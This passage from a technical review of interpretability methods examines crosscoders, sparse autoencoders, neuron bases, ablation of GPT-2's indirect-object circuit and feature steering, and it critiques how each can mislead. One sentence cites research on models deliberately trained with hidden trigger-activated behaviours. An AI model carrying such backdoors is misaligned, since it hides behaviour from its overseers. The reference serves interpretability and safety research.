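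Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in nearly the same direction. Some pairs fired together, as decoupling would predict. About 60 per cent fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests a real difference in when the two models use a concept, but not a new feature, because both models encode the concept in the same way.

To detect false exclusivity, Minder and colleagues went back to the base model's actual activations. Their test, *Latent Scaling*, finds the multiple β of the feature's chat direction that fits those activations best:

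β_base = the β that minimises Σₓ ‖β · fⱼ(x) · cⱼ − h_base(x)‖²

where h_base(x) is the base model's activation on input x. They computed β_chat in the same way and took the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 that it is equally present in both. For example, suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens, and the concept is present at equal strength on all 100 in the chat model and on 80 in the base model. Then ν is 0.8, even if bⱼ is zero. Fitting the crosscoder's error and its reconstruction separately shows which artefact is responsible. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the error, while decoupling leaves it in the part that other features rebuild.

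They also trained crosscoders with *BatchTopK*, a rule that keeps only the strongest activations in a batch of inputs, about 100 per token here, and sets the rest to zero. This replaces the penalty on length. A decoupled pair now takes up two of the limited places, where a shared feature would take one. The table shows how many features each crosscoder assigned to the fine-tuned model alone. The number in brackets is how many of those had a ν above 0.6 and so were false.

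| Fine-tuned model | Original penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 (2,132) | 134 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 (1,210) | 97 (13) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 (1,071) | 17 (2) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 (235) | 0 (0) |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 (58) | 0 (0) |

The medical and reasoning models were compared with a model that had already been fine-tuned. A researcher using the original crosscoder could have reported 59 new features from extra training on reasoning, but only one of them would have passed the test.

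BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared features. It selects a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. When Minder and colleagues chose the features for each model independently, they got more chat-only features, but the number that passed their test did not increase. The cutoff on Δ also excludes some genuine single-model features. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 BatchTopK features had ratios below 0.2, but only 134 counted as chat-only. The original crosscoder had 13 features with ratios below 0.2.

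### Whether the surviving features matter

Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features account for the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the chat-model contributions of a set of features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own using *KL divergence*. This measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero if they are identical.

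Switching all features to their chat-model contributions closed 78 per cent of the gap over the first few tokens of a response and 59 per cent over whole responses. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, switching the half with the higher Δ closed 50 per cent of the early gap, and switching the other half closed 6 per cent. In the original crosscoder, the half with higher Δ did no better than the other half, but ranking the features by Latent Scaling identified the influential ones.

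This is good evidence that Latent Scaling finds features that matter, and that Δ does too when used with BatchTopK. It is weaker evidence about the exclusive features themselves, because the top half contains 1,588 features and only 134 were chat-only. Much of the effect may also come from a few positions in the text. Chat models mark the start and end of each turn with special template tokens, and 40 per cent of the chat-only features fire mostly on these. Copying the chat model's activations at the template tokens alone closed the gap at least as well as the top half of the features did.

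Some individual features have clear effects. One fires on "How to build a bomb?" but not on a complaint about French people, while another fires on the complaint but not on the bomb question. When Minder and colleagues amplified the first on a question about making cheese, the chat model responded that it could not provide instructions, citing safety among other reasons. Amplifying the second produced a warning about harmful stereotypes. Both responses still went on to discuss cheese-making.

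None of this shows that fine-tuning created the features. As Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs. The patching experiment doesn't resolve this ambiguity either, because it uses only the chat model's later layers. Adding the same features to the base model and running the base model's later layers would show whether it could already respond to them.

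### How the dictionary shapes the difference

Activation differences within a single model also depend on the dictionary. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape. A blue square then activates "blue" and "square", a blue circle activates "blue" and "circle", and the intersection over union of their active features is 1/3. A larger dictionary for the same model might have nine features, one for each combination. The blue square and the blue circle then each activate a different feature, so the intersection over union is 0. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary because it needs only one active feature per object.

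Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use this example to explain what they found in real SAEs. They trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large SAE for GPT-2 Small to see whether those directions were combinations of simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. The second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, but a language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the correct feature out of five 73 per cent of the time.

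A broad feature can also divide into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, which is called *feature splitting*. Bricken and colleagues found that one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded plain text in a larger dictionary. Depending on the dictionary's size, a researcher could report that the same model treats digits and letters in base64 alike or differently.

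Small SAEs also lack some features. Leask and colleagues compared an SAE of 1,536 features with one of 768, and counted a feature as matched if the smaller SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Of the 1,536 features, 657 (43 per cent) had no match. Adding these to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent, so they carried information it had missed. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. When the phrase appeared, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's, so the model was representing something about "make sure" that the smaller SAE did not capture.

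SAEs of the same size agreed much better in this study, with 94 per cent of features matched. Barez and colleagues reported that fewer than half matched between SAEs that differ only in their random initialization, so agreement probably varies with the model, the dictionary size and the matching rule.

Absorption can produce a difference even when the dictionary has the right feature. For example, the feature for words starting with S may activate on a text with "small" but not on one with "short". Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that splitting can also leave a feature inactive when the information is present. They also describe a synthetic experiment with known true features, where an SAE that kept 20 active features per input recovered 98.4 per cent of them and one that kept 50 recovered 23.4 per cent. Researchers studying a language model don't have a list of its true features, so they can't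 check their setting this way.

### Random models and random dictionaries

An SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing might still produce features that look meaningful. Lamsiyah and colleagues review two kinds of control for this. One replaces parts of the SAE with random values to test how much of the apparent meaning depends on training the SAE. The other uses a language model with random weights to test how much depends on training the model. In several settings, SAEs for random and trained models received similar overall interpretability scores, so those scores cannot establish that a feature reflects something the model learned.

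Even a random transformer turns different tokens into different vectors, so a dictionary trained on its activations can learn to detect particular words. Some features would probably fire on French and others on English, because the two languages use different words. A researcher who finds such a difference in a trained model could run the same comparison on a randomised copy. The difference would be evidence of learning only if it were much larger than the copy's, and even then it wouldn't show which mechanism produces it.

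### Neurons instead of dictionaries

Researchers had largely given up on plain MLP neurons as units of explanation, but several groups returned to them in 2026.

Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE features on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They left a small set of units working, set the others to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits made of the neurons themselves were about a hundred times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B preserved nearly all of the preference, a result comparable to that of SAE features.

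They also traced how the chat version of this model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 influential neurons, they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, raising or lowering the neurons' activations changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named capitals of other states. Other researchers had earlier found similar steps in a different model using a trained dictionary, so these steps do not seem to be a product of the dictionary.

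*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that the classic examples of neurons with several jobs in image models came mostly from flawed architectures and weak tools. The usual explanation for such neurons is *superposition*, the idea that a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. For language models, the essay estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately.

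Its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse and predictable. In one mixture-of-experts model, keeping only about the strongest 8 per cent of neurons in the selected experts raised the prediction error by 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if the same rise in error is allowed. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. The full computation behind a single token is too large to read, though a circuit for one narrow task may be small enough.

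*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

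Researchers can use these findings to check claims that rest on a dictionary. If two conditions activate different SAE features but the same neurons to the same degree, the difference may come from how the dictionary divides activations into features. Neuron recordings also have no reconstruction error, which in an SAE can contain information that the features miss. Interventions are still necessary, because the three designs in the toy model would give identical recordings if a, b and c were neurons, and the "John" neuron shows that two prompts can activate the same neuron while having little else in common.

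Neurons may also help with the question that the crosscoder left open. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an existing model, so each neuron in the tuned model can be compared directly with its counterpart in the base model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) makes this comparison for models deliberately trained to misbehave, including some with hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. It finds that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. If the same is true of chat models, many chat-only features may be old neurons firing in new combinations or contexts. The connections between those neurons could still have changed, so showing that the base and chat models share a circuit would require damaging the same neurons in both and comparing what each model can no longer do.

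## Ablation and the backup heads of GPT-2

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a component is to damage that component and see what fails. The result can mislead because other parts of the model may compensate for the damage, and because it depends heavily on what the researcher replaces the component with. Both problems appear in the study of a small GPT-2 circuit that became the standard example of a circuit claim about a language model.

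*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, finishes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the paper calls the task *indirect object identification* (IOI). It measures success by the *logit difference*, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

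### The heads in the circuit

A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads that carries it out:

- **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John", attend to the first, and pass on its position. *Induction heads* do the same job with the help of *previous-token heads*.
- **S-inhibition heads** bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of later heads away from "John".
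- **Name movers**, three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0), attend to the remaining name and raise its score.
- **Negative name movers**, two heads in layers 10 and 11, lower the score of the name they attend to. They may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with *path patching*, which replaces a head's output along chosen routes only. They took the replacement outputs from sentences with three unrelated names. Patching only the direct route from a head to the scores measures the head's *direct effect*, which excludes its effects through later heads. The name movers had the largest positive direct effects.

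The explanation can also be tested on ordinary inputs. If the model discards the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence mentioned John instead. This is good evidence, obtained without ablation, that duplicate detection matters, but it does not show which heads detect the duplicates.

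### What happened without the name movers

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model and found eight other heads, which they called *backup name movers*, that now promoted the right name. Four of these had behaved much like name movers before the ablation. The others had attended to both names equally or favoured "John".

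The name movers would seem almost irrelevant from this ablation alone. Similarly, removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing every MLP layer after the first left the model unable to do the task.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the backups again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. When they removed the name movers, the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups' outputs at their normal values, the difference dropped by a further 0.57, so the backups' response helps preserve the answer. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

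Backups are hard to find in an undamaged model. Gong and colleagues prove that any score based on a component's own activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore ranked heads by how much the effect of removing each one grew once the name movers were gone. This ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for single-head ablation. When they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure dropped to 40 per cent, so the method had not simply found heads that matter in any damaged model.

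### Necessity and sufficiency

Redundancy can hide a component's effect even without a dormant backup. Suppose a model outputs max(A, B), and A and B are both 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both gives 0. Testing components one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

Two kinds of patching experiment help here, and Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, set out the distinction. Both use a normal input and a corrupted one that lacks the information the task needs. *Noising* runs the model on the normal input and inserts a component's value from the corrupted one, which tests whether the normal value is necessary. *Denoising* runs the model on the corrupted input and restores the component's normal value, which tests whether that value is sufficient. If A and B are both 0 on the corrupted input, the results for max(A, B), and for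 a model that computes min(A, B) instead, are these:

| Experiment | max(A, B) | min(A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal input | 1 | 1 |
| Noise A | 1 | 0 |
| Noise A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted input | 0 | 0 |
| Restore A | 1 | 0 |
| Restore A and B | 1 | 1 |

Noising alone would miss A in the max model, where A is sufficient but not necessary, and denoising alone would miss it in the min model, where A is necessary but not sufficient. "Sufficient" here means only that restoring the component is enough when combined with everything the corrupted input still supplies. A corrupted IOI sentence, for instance, still has the grammar that calls for a name.

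Researchers test whole circuits in a similar way, by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. This measure is called *faithfulness*. Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46. But a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model. A circuit can therefore score high on faithfulness and still leave out parts that can perform the task.

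For this reason, Wang and colleagues also tested *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both. In the max model, a circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, but removing A makes the circuit give 0 while the full model still gives 1. The IOI circuit's performance stayed close to the full model's when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. When they searched for sets that would make the circuit fail, they found gaps between the two of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. They could not say what the heads in those sets had in common.

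### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

"Removing" a head means replacing its output with something else, and the three usual replacements answer different questions:

- **Zero ablation** sets the output to zero. It asks what happens if the component adds nothing, not even a constant that later layers rely on.
- **Mean ablation** uses the component's average over a reference set of inputs. It asks what happens if the component stops distinguishing between those inputs.
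- **Resampling ablation** uses the component's value on another input, often chosen at random. It asks what happens if the component responds to the wrong input.

Suppose a head outputs 9 when the first name in the sentence is correct and 11 when the second is. Later layers subtract 10, then choose the first name if the result is negative and the second if it is positive. Mean ablation sets the head's output to 10, so the result is 0 and favours neither name. Resampling sets it to 9 or 11, which are normal values for the head but may indicate the wrong name for this sentence. Zero ablation sets it to 0, so the result is −10, which favours the first name ten times as strongly as the head ever does.

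Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm done by a misleading replacement "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they replaced a component's output with the constant that damages the model's predictions least. For the median head or MLP layer on the IOI task, the loss with this constant was 11 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 18 per cent under resampling and 33 per cent under mean ablation. This constant also carries no information about the particular sentence, so for a typical component in this task, most of the loss under the other three methods must come from spoofing.

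Mean ablation also depends on the reference set. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would have kept the signal that a name had occurred twice, which is part of what Wang and colleagues wanted to remove. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

### How the method changes the faithfulness score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They varied the procedure for the IOI circuit. Ablating individual connections between heads, instead of whole heads, gave much higher faithfulness scores. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. Ablating heads at every token, instead of sparing the positions specified in the circuit,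 also lowered the score. One reasonable combination, which ablated connections and spared the specified positions, gave a median well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 538 per cent, because the second prompt scores 1,000 per cent. Scores for individual IOI prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit can handle many sentences badly even when the average is 87 per cent.

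Some of this variation reflects a real difference in what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but can be left out under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. Three circuit-finding algorithms based on resampling had seemed to make mistakes on this model because their results were compared with the circuit for zero ablation. All three were perfect when compared with the circuit for resampling.

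The same applies to IOI, where zero ablation includes the components that make the model predict a name, while mean ablation over similar sentences keeps that fixed and isolates the choice of name. A faithfulness score is therefore informative only alongside the ablation used to compute it. Later audits also found that different samples of prompts can yield different circuits, and Makou and colleagues argue that a task can have many equally good circuits.

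### Self-repair in other models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found compensation similar to that of the IOI backups in a model of 7 billion parameters trained without *dropout*. Dropout disables random parts of a network during training, which favours redundancy, and Wang and colleagues suspected that it had produced the backups in GPT-2. The later finding rules it out as the general explanation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues replaced the output of whole attention layers as the model completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the answer, and late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. At the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

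Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They measured self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect on the correct token's score with the actual change in that score when the head was ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the correct token's score rose when the head was ablated.

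Some of this repair happens without backup heads. Before calculating the final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, and the division then amplifies whatever remains. If a head contributes 1 to a score of 5, removing it should leave 4. If the stream also shrinks by 10 per cent, the score is 4/0.9, or about 4.4, which recovers almost half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this offsets 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the stream's size the most, or holding the normalisation fixed. Gong and colleagues held it fixed in one test, and the IOI backup heads kept about 80 per cent of their extra importance, so normalisation explains little of the repair in that case.

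### Backups or counterweights

Rushing and Nanda also found the IOI backups copying names in ordinary text, so these heads are not reserved for emergencies. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually a *counterweight*, a unit that was opposing the damaged component all along. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the answer. They varied this signal in steps and measured the contribution of other units, fitting

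E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 when the neuron has its normal value, 0 when it is halfway between its values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 when it has the opposite statement's value. A counterweight has a negative γ. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the unit contributes −2 normally and +1 when λ is 0. Someone who compared only those two runs would see a rise of 3 and might conclude that a backup had switched on. In fact, the unit follows the same straight line throughout.

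This scale also shows why zero ablation can mislead. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, setting it to 0 on the true statement corresponds to λ = −2, which goes past its value on the false statement. Setting it to 0 on the false statement corresponds to λ = 2, which strengthens the signal that the ablation was meant to remove.

Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines also predicted contributions at intermediate values that Ahmad and colleagues had kept out of the fit. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, all as counterweights. This is good evidence against a sudden switch for those seven, but the other three remain unexplained, and most of the evidence comes from a single true-or-false task.

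Gong and colleagues' results also fit a gradual response. The backups' contribution grew step by step as more name movers were removed, and it was already 0.57 in the intact model, so "dormant" is too strong a word for them as a group. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed ten heads that retrieve earlier text, the backups' response grew, while heads that suppress repeated tokens gradually stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so these backups must be reacting to a change that reaches them by another route.

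### A feature whose main head changed

The choice of ablation can also change which head seems to drive an SAE feature. In a forum post, a hobbyist described training an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature fired when a recent word or phrase occurred again. To find its source, the author ablated the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences that each contained a repeated token:

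| Head | Change in feature, zero ablation | Change in feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the feature's main source under zero ablation, but under mean ablation head 2 has the largest effect, and removing it makes the feature stronger.

This result does not rule out a role for head 3, because the averages came from the same sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 signals repetition in much the same way each time, its average could preserve the signal. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using sentences with three names. The two methods did agree on another feature, which fell by about 30 per cent when head 6 was ablated either way. The case shows that a ranking can change with the method, but not how often this happens, because it covers only one model and one layer,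 with effect sizes from a single run and no resampling.

### Null and positive results

If ablating a component has no effect, the model does not need that component's normal value on the tested inputs, given the replacement used and with everything else left intact. The model may still use the component when it is not ablated. Ruling this out requires further tests, such as restoring the component on corrupted inputs and ablating it together with possible backups.

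If an ablation has an effect, the output depends on whether the component has its normal value or the replacement. The effect may come from lost information, a missing constant or a misleading replacement. Lost information is more likely if mean and resampling ablation agree, and ablating similar components as a control helps to rule out general disruption. Even then, the size of the effect is a poor measure of the component's importance, because self-repair can shrink it and spoofing can inflate it.

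Null results matter especially for claims of separate circuits, which rest partly on showing that damage leaves one condition unharmed. Suppose the output is A on inputs of kind P and max(A, B) on inputs of kind Q, with A and B both 1. Removing A reduces the output to 0 on P but leaves it at 1 on Q, so A looks like part of a circuit used only for P. But if A and B are both 0 on a corrupted Q input, restoring A alone brings the output back to 1. A therefore works for both kinds of input, and removing it has no effect on Q because B is a backup.

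## Steering conversational features to improve reasoning

Researchers can also test a feature by steering it instead of removing it. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that reasoning models simulate a conversation among several points of view, a "society of thought", and that this improves their answers beyond the effect of a longer chain of thought. Their most striking evidence is that steering a single "conversational surprise" feature doubled a model's accuracy at an arithmetic game.

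### Conversation in the text and in the activations

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary chat models, including a close relative of each reasoning model. A language model then read every chain of thought and counted four kinds of conversational behaviour: questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliations. After adjusting for length and comparing only answers to the same problem, they found that questions followed by answers were 35 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's text than in that of its relative DeepSeek-V3, and shifts of perspective were 21 points more common. For QwQ-32B, the gaps on the four behaviours ranged from 29 to 46 points.

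The definitions are broad enough that "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, though one person checking a sum might write the same thing. The counts confirm that reasoning models question and correct themselves more than ordinary models do, but whether to call that a conversation is a matter of description.

To look for a matching difference in activations, Kim and colleagues fed chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and three ordinary models into one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded which SAE features fired. DeepSeek-R1's text activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise, and activated them more evenly. But these activations come from Llama reading the text, so they don't show that DeepSeek-R1 used more varied features while writing it.

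The feature labels are also very broad. In the dictionary that Kim and colleagues used for steering, a language model labelled 15,436 of 32,768 features as related to expertise and another 5,455 as related to personality. Because these make up almost two thirds of all features, a text with more active "personality and expertise" features may just have more active features overall. Longer texts give more features a chance to activate, so the count needs a correction for length. Kim and colleagues describe such a correction for their steered texts but not for this comparison.

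### Steering the surprise feature

For the steering experiment, they switched to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a far smaller model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For each feature of an SAE for layer 15, they collected about 50 passages that activated it and had a language model judge which were conversational. They picked feature 30939 from the features that fired mostly in conversation and near the start of sentences. It fires on words like "Oh!", and 65.7 per cent of its passages were conversational, which puts it in the top 1 per cent of features. They chose it because research on human conversation links expressions of surprise to changes of perspective.

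Steering added the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token the model wrote:

h′ₜ = hₜ + s·d

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, d is the feature's direction in the SAE's dictionary, and s is the steering strength. Kim and colleagues tried strengths from −15 to 15 in steps of 5, and dropped the two extremes because they lowered accuracy. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, it could make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

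The unsteered model solved 27.1 per cent of 1,024 Countdown problems. Steering at a strength of +10 raised this to 54.8 per cent, and steering at −10 lowered it to 23.8 per cent. At +10, each chain of thought also contained about six more checks of a result against the target and, after adjustment for length, about two more question-and-answer exchanges.

Kim and colleagues compared steering the surprise feature with steering 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, each tested on 16 problems. The surprise feature improved accuracy much more than either group did on average. Accuracy was 4.2 percentage points higher with the conversational features than with the non-conversational ones (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8).

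So an arbitrary feature would not produce the full gain, but it is less clear that conversation explains the rest. The random conversational features also had to fire near the start of sentences, while features in the other group did not have to. The 4.2-point difference could therefore come from features that affect how sentences begin, whether or not they relate to conversation. Each feature was tested on only 16 problems, so one extra correct answer raises its score by more than 6 points, and the results can't reliably show which of the 600 features would have done as well as the surprise feature.

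### Longer search as an explanation

One of Kim and colleagues' examples suggests a simpler account. The model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote one short paragraph and gave an equation containing 2.5 and 1.5, which were not among the given numbers. With steering at +10, it started with "Okay, so I have this problem", tried a long series of combinations and eventually found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77).

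In Countdown, a model that tries more combinations is more likely to hit the target, and the accuracies are not adjusted for response length. The steered opening also resembles DeepSeek-R1's usual style, so the added direction may have switched the smaller model from brief answers to the long search it had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Two unsteered runs would test this, one forced to begin with the same words as the steered run and one forced to keep trying for as many tokens.

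Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to divide the effect into an indirect part, which goes through behaviours such as checking and setting subgoals, and a direct part. They estimated the indirect part at 0.066 and the direct part at 0.228, so the behaviours they counted account for about 22 per cent of the total. The direct part covers any effect that does not pass through those behaviours, and could easily include the effect of trying more combinations.

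### What an added direction tests

Reconstruction error, at least, cannot explain the gain. Write the activation as h = b + Dz + e, where b is a constant, D is the dictionary, z holds the feature strengths and e is the SAE's error. The error-preserving edit that Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changes the strengths from z to z′:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

If only one feature changes, and it rises by s, then D(z′ − z) is s·d, which is exactly the steering formula.

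Rebuilding the activation from the edited strengths would also change parts of it that the edit did not target. Suppose that h is (3, 2) and the SAE has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). It assigns them strengths of 2 and 1.5, so it rebuilds (2, 1.5) and misses (1, 0.5). Deleting the first feature with the error-preserving edit gives (1, 2). Deleting it and passing on the rebuilt vector gives (0, 1.5), which also changes the second coordinate. Even with a null edit, where z′ equals z, the rebuilt vector differs from h, while the error-preserving formula returns h unchanged.

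The formula also shows that negative steering differs from removing a feature. Removal subtracts the feature's current strength times d, which changes nothing at tokens where the feature is inactive. Steering at −10 subtracts 10·d at every token. Feature 30939 is active on about one token in 6,000 of ordinary text, so steering gives nearly every token the equivalent of a strength of −10, although this kind of SAE never assigns negative strengths. Even this severe intervention lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, or about 34 of 1,024 problems. One would expect a larger drop if the model depended heavily on this direction for the problems it solves without steering.

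Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend further controls, and each bears on a different weakness of the experiment:

- **Matched magnitude.** In the comparison with random features, Kim and colleagues set each strength to twice that feature's own maximum on sampled text. Features with larger maxima therefore received larger pushes. Edits of equal size, including some along random directions, would separate the kind of feature from the force of the push.
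- **Naturally occurring values.** A strength of twice the maximum lies, by construction, outside anything in the sample. Setting the feature to values it takes on real text, at tokens where it might plausibly fire, would say more about its normal role.
- **Side effects.** Kim and colleagues report steered accuracy only for Countdown. A direction that encourages long searches might help there and do harm on problems that need a short, exact answer.

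Successful steering doesn't show that an SAE has found the right unit, either. Lamsiyah and colleagues review a benchmark on making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Adding the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while a version that used SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap, but someone who only wants to control a model's output may not need one.

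### From one feature to a society of thought

The steering result supports the limited causal claim that pushing one model's activations along this direction makes it search longer or better on Countdown. The edit is made at layer 15, about halfway through the model, so it can do more than promote the next word, unlike some of the final-layer edits that change reflection and backtracking. But the experiment does not show that the unsteered model uses the feature when solving problems, that different perspectives depend on different components, or that DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 80 times larger, works the same way.

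Removing the feature would test its natural role more directly. A researcher could let the model solve problems without steering and find the tokens where the feature fires. Subtracting the feature at its actual strength on those tokens would show whether the model stops reconsidering its approach. Raising the feature to a value it naturally takes, in attempts that failed, would test whether it is enough to make the model reconsider.

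Kim and colleagues have separate evidence from training. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and questions and conflicts of perspective became more frequent, although neither was directly rewarded. In another experiment, they trained models on either dialogues or single-voice solutions to the same problems before starting reinforcement learning. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model trained on dialogues had an accuracy of about 38 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the one trained on single-voice solutions. For a Llama model of similar size, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent.

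This supports the wider claim better than the steering does, because it concerns how models learn to reason without anyone editing their activations. But the two kinds of training text differ in more than the number of speakers. In Kim and colleagues' examples, the dialogue includes a failed attempt and a correction, while the monologue goes straight to the solution. Training on monologues that include mistakes and corrections might work just as well, and comparing them with the dialogues would isolate the effect of having several speakers.

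### How a patch can use a dormant route

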